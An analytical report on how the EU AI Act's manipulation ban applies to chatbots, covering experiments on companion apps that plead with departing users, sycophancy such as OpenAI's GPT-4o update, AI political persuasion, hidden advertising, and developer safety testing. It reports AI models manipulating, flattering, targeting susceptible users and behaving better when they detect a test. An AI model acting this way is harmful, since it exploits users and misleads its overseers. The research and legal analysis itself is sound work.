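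Vague bans also favour large firms. An opinion from specialist lawyers is a small expense for OpenAI, but it may cost a start-up as much as an engineer's salary. *Cantoni* adds to this burden, because courts are unlikely to excuse a company for not taking advice it couldn't afford.

Defenders of vague bans answer that precise ones are easier to evade. For example, a chatbot that isn't allowed to plead with its user could start a gripping story instead. Precise bans also become outdated quickly. The EU's 2021 proposal, which was limited to subliminal techniques, would have been nearly useless against chatbots by the time it applied.

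Kaplow's point about frequency helps to weigh these arguments. Suppose, using invented figures, that legislators can write a general standard for EUR 1 million or research and write a detailed list of forbidden techniques for EUR 5 million. Checking one product costs its developer EUR 50,000 under the standard and EUR 10,000 under the list.

| Number of similar products | Total cost with the standard | Total cost with the list |
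|---|---|---|
| 20 | EUR 2 million | EUR 5.2 million |
| 100 | EUR 6 million | EUR 6 million |
| 1,000 | EUR 51 million | EUR 15 million |

The list is cheaper than the standard only when it applies to more than 100 products. If developers invent new techniques and legislators have to redo the list from scratch, each new version must apply to at least 125 products to repay its cost.

Evasion matters even more, because a large number of products favours a rule only if the rule catches roughly what the standard would have caught. If the list lets through an extra EUR 60,000 of harm per product and saves only EUR 40,000 in legal costs, it is worse than the standard however many products there are.

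The answer may therefore differ between kinds of manipulation. Pleading with users not to leave is common, recognisable and similar across companion apps, so it suits a specific rule. Techniques nobody has seen yet can only fall under a general standard. EU consumer law already combines the two, with a blacklist for familiar tricks and a general clause for the rest. Washington's list is open-ended for a similar reason, but Article 5(1)(a) has only a general clause.

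Precedent could supply the missing rules if decisions are published with their reasons. The first provider to face a case would then bear most of the burden of finding out what the standard means, and its competitors would benefit from the result.

### Writing Article 5 in formal logic

If the ban were precise enough, a computer could check whether a product complied. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, took a first step by translating parts of Article 5 into a logic of obligations and entering them in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. In the formal version of the manipulation ban, any AI system ought to be prohibited if it deploys a subliminal technique, results in harm and has the purpose of distorting behaviour.

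This makes the structure of the ban exact: the prohibition follows when all the conditions hold together. The software proved that an invented system that met the conditions of a ban was prohibited. When the researchers left out one of the facts, it found a counterexample, showing that the conclusion no longer followed. But the formula works in only one direction, so failing to prove that a system is prohibited doesn't prove that it is allowed.

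The study does not define the terms that cause most disputes. It treats "subliminal technique", "harm" and "distort behaviour" as inputs, so a person must decide whether each one applies before the software can process it. The formula also omits much of the adopted text.

| Part of Article 5(1)(a) | Adopted text | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Subliminal |
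| Distortion | Objective or effect | Purpose only |
| Decision | Appreciably impaired and changed | Not included |
| Harm | Significant, of any kind | Physical or psychological, of any degree |

In all four respects, the formula is closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the Act, although the paper quotes the Act's wording next to it. Correcting this by adding "manipulative technique" as another input would take a few lines of code, but it would not help settle what counts as manipulative.

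Lawniczak suggests handling vague expressions with fuzzy logic, though this was not tried in the experiments. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. For example, "losing an hour's sleep every night is significant harm" might get a value of 0.4. Somebody would still have to justify the 0.4 and decide at what value a company should be fined. Lawniczak expects more from formalising the detailed rules and technical standards that should follow the Act, but those for the manipulation bans do not yet exist.

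## How does the EU test apply to persuasive behaviours that have been measured?

Lawniczak translated the EU ban into formal logic, but a person still had to judge whether a chatbot manipulates people, distorts their decisions and harms them. Experiments now help with those judgements for four persuasive behaviours: appeals to users who are about to leave, flattery, political argument and concealed selling. The experiments are good at showing whether a behaviour works, but rarely measure serious harm.

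The experiments probably didn't breach the ban, since the Act doesn't cover research and testing before release. The question is therefore whether a company could lawfully offer the same behaviour to the public in the EU. It would meet the first condition in all four cases by supplying the system there.

### Appeals to users who are about to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, 12% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A company can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

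In an audit of six popular companion apps, researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two members of the team judged which ones were manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
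| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is 31%. The most common tactic was to make users feel they were leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot suggested it would suffer, or pretended to hold the user back physically.

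The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
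| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

The begging and the pretended grab fit the European Commission's definition of a manipulative technique. They would also be hard to call "merely incidental", because they appeared after only four exchanges and Flourish didn't use them. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether such replies come from the companies' instructions or from training, but this doesn't matter on the Commission's reading of "purposefully".

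The promise of "one more thing" is a harder case. A friend might say the same, and it is hardly manipulative if something worth hearing follows. It was also the most effective reply. In a further experiment, people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to give up the app or warn others about it, so a company that watches only for complaints would probably keep it.

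The experiment gives strong evidence of changed behaviour because it assigned replies at random. It is less clear that the replies impaired anyone's ability to decide. In three quarters of the 250 conversations examined in which people had answered a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A button for ending the conversation was on the screen throughout. Someone who leaves a minute after saying they will has been delayed, but their ability to decide is hardly "substantially reduced", the Commission's standard. An authority would have a better case under the Act's own word, "appreciably", since many people stayed to argue or be polite even though they still wanted to leave.

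These results clearly do not meet the harm condition. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral one, which would add up to about eight hours if it happened every evening for a year. Repeated appeals might make people dependent, but De Freitas and colleagues leave psychological harm to future research. A provider could also point to De Freitas's earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness. The Commission accepts that kind of argument in its example of a stop-smoking chatbot.

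### What audits of companion apps add

Two projects in 2026 examined companion apps more broadly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script to sign up, explore each app, buy a subscription and go through the steps for cancelling it. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Other members of the team then marked every manipulative design they found in the recordings.

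*AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same group, the AI Accountability Lab, reports 276 dark patterns and 171 human-like features across the five apps. When users left, characters often expressed hurt or confusion and asked them to justify leaving, especially if the users said they would stop using the app. Three apps scored the "relationship" with a character and unlocked features as the score rose. Linky also had slot-machine games. These resemble the Guidelines' example of a game that uses unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively. The European Commission considers that such a game can breach Article 5(1)(b) if it seriously harms children.

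These counts show that manipulative design is common, but they don't measure its effect on users. The AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that this effect is difficult to confirm, but argues that choosing designs known to be manipulative is enough to show the designer's intent. That inference is weak, because Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern as a design that benefits the designer at the user's expense "regardless of designer intent", so identifying one doesn't prove intent. Even if it did, proof of intent would help with the condition on distortion but not with the condition on harm.

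The second project tested conversations. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, worked with the European consumer organisation BEUC. Its testers invented three vulnerable users and chatted as them, for about half an hour at a time, over roughly six weeks:

- "Mark", who wanted something like a girlfriend, used Replika.
- "Maya", who wanted advice on her mental health and on violence in a relationship, used Character.AI.
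- "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI.

The clinic found that Replika had strong safeguards but fostered dependency, while Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. Since each invented person used only one app, some of the difference may come from the person.

The results on age are more useful to an authority. Character.AI and My AI rejected testers who declared an age below the limit, but accepted the same email address with a higher age. When testers hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had declared, both chatbots continued the conversation, while Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18. A provider whose chatbot ignores such hints will have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen harm to children.

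The clinic claims that AI companions breach Article 5(1)(a) through their design, but also finds that unclear definitions and the harm threshold limit the article's use. Its tests don't support the claim of a breach, because the users were invented and nobody was harmed. Its account of the obstacles is more convincing. It rightly objects that the threshold indirectly allows manipulation up to a certain point.

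The clinic creates part of the uncertainty about definitions itself by linking "purposefully" to a product's intended use, which the Commission keeps separate from a manipulative objective.

### Flattery learned from users' approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

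Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which trained language models to win approval from simulated users. One model encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to such manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

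Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared 11 models' answers to requests for personal advice with human answers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in about half of a set of Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. These percentages may no longer hold, because the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than the 11 tested.

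In experiments with more than 2,400 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on user approval therefore has a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

Flattery of this kind closely matches the Commission's account of manipulation that a system learns from human feedback. One of the papers the Commission cites there has "sycophancy" in its title. The behaviour in the 2% experiment would be especially hard to excuse as incidental, because the model singled out the people who were susceptible to it. By contrast, a chatbot that politely praises everyone's poems equally is inaccurate, but it isn't necessarily exploiting a weakness.

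OpenAI could argue that it withdrew the update quickly, which counts as a mitigating measure. The ban already applied in April 2025, but the Act's penalties did not begin until August. A company that released a similar update today would have a weaker defence, because OpenAI's explanation made the risk public.

Research has partly settled whether flattery distorts decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that it changed what people intended to do, and a person who refuses to apologise after consulting a flattering chatbot has plausibly taken a decision she would not otherwise have taken. An authority could argue that the chatbot impaired her decision by leaving out the other person's side. The company would reply that she gave a one-sided account and could have asked a friend.

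The harm is much harder to assess because it varies between users. For most people, flattery may only prolong a family quarrel, but the plaintiffs in the American lawsuits allege that it fed delusions and contributed to deaths. An experiment with 2,400 participants would probably miss an outcome that affects one user in 100,000, but a chatbot with 100 million users would produce 1,000 such cases. An authority could act on these cases under the Guidelines, because the Commission's example of a well-being chatbot breaches the ban if "certain users" are likely to suffer serious harm. The authority would still need evidence that flattery caused the harm and that these users were not already becoming ill.

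### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

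GPT-4o changed people's views about 40% more in conversation than through a short written message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. The researchers also measured what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Added effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selecting the replies that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-source models) | 2.3 |
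| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving it information about the user | 0.4 |

The most persuasive models made many factual claims. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the training and instructions that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

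*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared AI with skilled humans. Its 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They changed people's views by 8.3 points, and AI changed them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

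The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

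Being very persuasive is not in itself a manipulative technique. A chatbot that openly argues for a carbon tax with accurate evidence comes close to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, even if it is more persuasive than a world champion debater. AI's speed complicates this, because nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat. But a long leaflet has the same problem, and an authority would need more than the number of claims to call the chat manipulative.

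An authority has a stronger argument when the model makes false claims. The Commission notes that systems may learn deceptive techniques simply because deception improves their performance, and this could apply to a model that a campaign has trained to persuade. The campaign could hardly rely on the exception for hallucination, which doesn't cover elections. But the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded anyone. A model told to produce more factual claims may run out of true ones, and the extra errors may not make it more persuasive.

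The ban also applies only if a person's decision changes, and these studies measure opinions more often than decisions. A rating that moves from 40 to 52 is not obviously a changed decision. The experiment with Save the Children comes closer to meeting the test because donating is a decision.

The persuasive behaviours that have been measured almost never meet the condition of significant harm. A voter who changes her mind about a carbon tax has suffered no physical, psychological or financial injury. The Commission mentions broader harm to society, but mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. Even a chatbot that tricks people into voting on the wrong day would be a difficult case. The adopted text of Article 5(1)(a) doesn't limit the kinds of harm, so a court could count the loss of a vote, but the Commission doesn't list it among the main types of harm.

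Another EU law, the 2024 regulation on political advertising, restricts the use of personal data to target voters. According to the Commission, complying with it helps keep targeted political advertising within the bounds of lawful persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information was the least effective of the four changes. A campaign could obey the restrictions by using no personal data and still deploy a chatbot trained to say whatever persuades people most.

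### Concealed selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested hidden advertising in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. About 2,000 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling them. With ordinary search placement, 22% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% when a chatbot tried to persuade them.

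Most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. When the researchers told it to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten noticed. Labelling the books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

An earlier experiment with 179 people gave similar results on detection. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted personalised product advertisements into a chatbot's answers. Participants had difficulty recognising the advertisements and rated answers more highly when they contained unlabelled advertisements. Once participants learned about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative.

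Of the four behaviours, concealed selling most clearly meets the conditions on technique and distortion. A chatbot that presents a paid recommendation as its own neutral judgement gives people misleading information about why they are seeing it, and this changes what many of them choose. It also prevents them from understanding how the AI system may affect their behaviour, and the Commission regards that understanding as part of an informed decision.

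A visible label weakens the argument but doesn't eliminate it. The chatbot no longer hides who is paying, so an authority would have to show that its sales talk was manipulative in some other way, for example because it invented faults in competing books.

Whether the harm is significant depends almost entirely on the product. Someone steered to a slightly worse novel loses an evening at most, but the harm would be significant if the same chatbot used the same sentences to steer a pensioner into an investment that lost him his savings. A company that sells advertising space in a general chatbot may not know in advance which kind of product it will promote. It could reduce the risk considerably by refusing advertisements for loans, investments and medical treatments.

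Consumer law, which has no harm threshold, is a more natural remedy for the novel. The UCPD's blacklist already forbids traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid placements. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

### The condition that decides most cases

| Behaviour | Is there a prohibited technique? | Does it impair and change a decision? | Is significant harm likely? |
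|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to users who are leaving | Probably | It changes behaviour, but impairment is unsettled | Not on the results so far |
| Flattery learned from approval | Probably, if it exploits weaknesses | Plausibly | Unsettled: perhaps for a small minority |
| Political persuasion | Only if it deceives or manipulates | It changes opinions, and sometimes decisions | Usually not |
| Concealed selling | Yes, if the payment is hidden | Yes | Only for some products |

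Significant harm is the only condition that none of the experiments establishes. The researchers measured seconds, messages, ratings and choices of books. One reason is that a university would stop an experiment on ethical grounds if it seemed likely to drive participants into addiction or debt. The best evidence of serious harm will therefore come from companies' records, medical reports and lawsuits, where it is much harder to prove what caused it.

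Longer studies help only to a degree. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. To find out which caused which, researchers could give some users a chatbot that pleads with them to stay when they try to leave and others one that says goodbye, then compare the groups after several months.

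Even that experiment might not settle a case. Suppose the begging raised users' average score on a dependence questionnaire from 30 to 36 out of 100. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines indicates whether a six-point increase is significant, so a provider could run an excellent study and still not know whether its product was legal.

An authority doesn't need to identify a victim, but the Commission wants the effects on individuals to be significant. This matters most for political persuasion, where any damage would be to an election.

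*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, a paper from Lund University, argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only through continued interaction with a companion chatbot. If so, a provider can't identify everyone at risk in advance, and a 15-minute experiment will tend to underestimate the harm.

For most of what chatbots do to keep people talking, agreeing or buying, whether Article 5(1)(a) applies depends on whether the harm is significant. The other conditions decide fewer cases. In political cases, an authority may fail to prove the first condition, because an accurate argument is not a prohibited technique. In the worst flattery cases, where a user has died, nobody would dispute that the harm was significant, and the argument would be about causation.

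## What can a developer do before release?

Before releasing a chatbot in the EU, a developer can test it, build in safeguards, tell users about its limits and ask an authority for advice. These steps reduce the risk of breaching Article 5(1)(a), because the European Commission's Guidelines take into account what harm a provider could have foreseen and what it did to prevent it. They don't guarantee that the chatbot is lawful.

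### What testing the Act allows

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before an AI system reaches the market. The European Commission says this exemption covers experiments with techniques that Article 5(1)(a) might ban in a consumer product. A company may therefore build a chatbot that pleads with paid volunteers not to leave, and measure how long they stay in a laboratory test. A separate exemption covers systems that researchers build solely for science, for example to study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli.

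The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. In the Commission's example, a city wants to test facial recognition on volunteers in its streets during carnival. The city must follow the Act's rules unless it tests in a regulatory sandbox (a trial under an authority's supervision) or under the Act's special regime for real-world tests. That regime is of little use to most chatbot developers because Article 60 reserves it for certain high-risk systems and leaves the Article 5 bans in place.

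Experiments on a live product have even less protection. Technology companies often give a new version to a small share of their users and compare the results, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. By then the product is on the market, so the exemption for pre-release testing no longer applies. Giving the software away doesn't exempt it either, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

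### What the Commission expects of providers

The bans also apply to general-purpose systems, so they cover a chatbot that wasn't designed for a particular use. A provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that others are reasonably likely to use directly in that way. The Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable problems, as far as the measures are feasible and proportionate. To make its measures verifiable, a provider should probably keep records of what it tested and changed.

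| Measure | How it can help the provider | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Finds likely harms before users do | Counts against a provider that ignores the results |
| Filters and safer training | Make manipulation rarer and serious harm less likely | May fail in long or unusual conversations |
| Disclosure | Helps users make informed decisions | People can be manipulated by a chatbot they know is an AI |
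| User controls | Let people limit or end their use | Help least the people who find it hard to stop |
| Terms of use | Forbid business customers to manipulate people | Don't change how the model behaves |

The Commission also gives credit for following industry standards. None exists for manipulation yet, so an authority would probably compare a provider's tests with those of its competitors. If Google tests its models on thousands of people, a large competitor that does no testing with people will have trouble claiming that its own work is state of the art.

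### From what the model said to what the provider did

Suppose two companion chatbots use the same guilt-inducing message to persuade a user to stop taking his heart medication. One provider had tested thousands of conversations about medication, blocked nearly all such replies and kept monitoring for the rest. The other had done no testing. Under the Guidelines, only the first provider can argue that the manipulation was "merely incidental" and that it had taken suitable steps against the harm.

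This approach suits language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. An authority has to judge a product with perhaps millions of users, and it can learn little from a single transcript about how often a behavior occurs.

Safeguards do not guarantee a defence, because a court could read the ban more strictly than the Commission does. They may also fail, and a chatbot that remains reasonably likely to cause significant harm meets the harm condition even if its provider has spent heavily on filters.

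Testing can also create evidence against the provider. If a test shows that a chatbot makes some users dependent, the provider can no longer call that dependence unforeseeable. Skipping the test does not remove this risk, because the Commission asks what a provider could reasonably have foreseen, including what it chose not to find out. Testing is therefore safer only if the provider is willing to delay or change its product when the results are bad.

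### A separate duty for the most advanced models

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes one voluntary way to meet this requirement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its practices fit the Code.

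The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four specified systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. Under the Code's definition, a model creates a risk of harmful manipulation if it enables the "strategic distortion" of what large numbers of people, or powerful decision-makers, believe or do. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised conversations.

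| | Code of Practice | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The most advanced general-purpose models | Any AI system |
| Who is influenced | Large populations or powerful decision-makers | Any person or group |
| Are changed beliefs enough? | Yes | No, a decision must change |
| Can honest persuasion count? | Yes | No |
| What the provider must do | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Not supply or use the system |
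| Who decides what is acceptable | The provider first, under the AI Office's supervision | Authorities and courts |

A model that could shift millions of voters with accurate arguments is a concern under the Code, though it probably uses no technique prohibited by Article 5(1)(a). A companion chatbot that ruins one user's health could breach that article but hardly fits the Code's definition of manipulation. If the same chatbot made many people dependent on it, its developer would have to consider this as a risk other than manipulation, because the Code lists public mental health among the things a systemic risk can affect.

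Before release, a developer that follows the Code must:

1. identify the systemic risks that the model could create;
2. analyse each one, partly through model evaluations;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified in advance;
4. add safeguards if they are not, and then start again from the first step.

Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

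The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. A start-up that builds a companion app on someone else's model normally isn't one of them, because the chapter covers models, not the products built on them. The start-up still has to obey the ban, but it may get little help from the model developer's assessment, which concerns elections and mass persuasion more than one person's attachment to an app.

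The third step gives developers a lot of discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms providers still partly define for themselves. She considers access to documents and models only a start, because developers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as separate decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Seeing these choices is especially important for manipulation, because there is no agreed measure of when a model is too persuasive.

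### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its set of rules for severe risks from advanced models, in September 2025. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

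Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", thresholds above which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One of these thresholds is for manipulation. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model is below every threshold, the company considers its risk acceptable for the purposes of the framework. If the model has reached the manipulation threshold, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it.

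A model can be well below this threshold and still breach the EU ban. The framework treats manipulation as something a malicious person does with a model on a large scale, while Article 5(1)(a) also covers a chatbot that unintentionally manipulates its own users. The framework also lets the company consider whether rival models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Under the ban, a provider can't defend a manipulative chatbot by pointing out that others are just as bad.

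Google DeepMind (2026) itself calls the threshold "exploratory". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the company's largest published test of manipulation. It reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, each on public policy, finance or health.

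Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
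- **Given only a goal.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- **No AI.** Participants read one-sided information cards.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it with what they believed were real stakes. They could put a small bonus into the fund, donate it to a campaign or spend it on a food supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, campaign groups and supplements were all fictitious.

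| Topic | Did the AI change views more than the cards did? | Did telling it to manipulate add to the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Not detectably |
| Finance | Yes | Only among people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way |
| Health | Only among people who had disagreed, and only when told to manipulate | Yes, among people who had disagreed |

A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. The 8.8% is more worrying for developers, because nobody had asked for manipulation. But it doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use, where it normally has no such goal.

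The model used these tactics more than three times as often when told to, but it did not detectably change more minds on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them when people were already resisting.

This makes an authority's case harder to prove, because the authority has to show that a prohibited technique changed people's decisions. A provider could cite such a result to argue that its chatbot persuades through information and that the occasional guilt trip makes no difference. But an average effect can hide a small group of people on whom guilt works very well.

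### Which legal conditions the tests miss

Akbulut and colleagues measure fairly directly whether a model uses a prohibited technique, the first condition of the ban. But their eight tactics don't include flattery, which was the problem with GPT-4o, or pretended affection, so a companion model could pass the test and still be manipulative.

The researchers' measure only partly covers the second condition, an impaired and changed decision. Investing a bonus is a decision, but the researchers count every change of mind, including those that followed a good argument. They therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

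The tests don't establish significant harm because the researchers, for ethical reasons, chose outcomes that "fall short" of the Act's threshold. They also left companionship, romance, mental health and the targeting of vulnerable people to future research, although these are the areas where the ban is most likely to matter. Results in one country or on one topic poorly predicted results in the others. People in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so developers may learn little about Bulgarians from a test on Americans.

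Google DeepMind has continued to test newer models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, including threat models and independent testing.

Other developers have focused on how their models behave towards ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through usage policies and rules for its models. Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, have covered sycophancy since GPT-5. Later in 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, to its standard tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports how often the model flattered or deceived simulated users or encouraged their delusions.

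These tests address the subject of Article 5(1)(a) more closely than a threshold for mass persuasion does, but they examine only what the model writes. They can't measure the harm it causes, because a simulated user can't lose sleep, money or friends. Simulation can also distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people. A model that detects a test may also behave better in it than with customers, so the Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of such deception.

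Monitoring after release can fill part of this gap. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed using real-world data to complement pre-release tests. A developer can prepare by deciding before release what it will monitor, such as heavy use at night, and what result would make it change the product.

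### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising some facts over others. Under the Spec, models should also avoid sycophancy and support users' relationships with other people.

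Anthropic's January 2026 constitution allows its model Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency.

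| | Article 5(1)(a) | The two companies' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Must a decision change? | Yes | No |
| Must significant harm be likely? | Yes | No |
| True statements that mislead | Banned only if all the conditions are met | Forbidden |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence | Banned only if all the conditions are met | Discouraged |
| If a model breaks the rule | The company can face a fine of up to 7% of turnover | The company decides what to do |

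The companies' rules are much stricter about individual messages than the law is. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed breaks the spirit of both of the companies' documents the first time it does so, and nobody has to prove that the user lost anything. Such a rule is also easier for a developer to apply than Article 5(1)(a), because a tester can judge a reply without predicting what will happen to the user months later.

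The rules are also weaker because they describe how a model should behave, and training doesn't always achieve that. An authority would look at the chatbot's actual behaviour and its likely effects, so a good rule that the model often fails to follow is a poor defence. The rule could even be used against the company, since writing that a model must not flatter people shows that the company knows flattery can be a problem. If it advertises the rule and the model regularly breaks it, the company may also be misleading consumers.

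### Asking for an answer in advance

Before releasing a chatbot in the EU, a cautious developer can ask whether it is legal in three main places, but none of them can give a final answer.

Regulatory sandboxes offer the most protection. A company agrees on a plan with an authority, then develops or tests its system for a limited time under that authority's supervision. Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to other people. At the end, it receives a report on what it did and learned. The Act doesn't clearly extend the protection from fines to the period after release, when most harm from a companion chatbot would occur.

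A sandbox could work well for a narrow question, such as whether a new farewell message keeps people talking against their wishes. It is less suited to testing for dependence, which may take months to develop. Participants must give informed consent to real-world tests, and people who know that a chatbot may try to keep them talking will probably resist it more than ordinary customers do.

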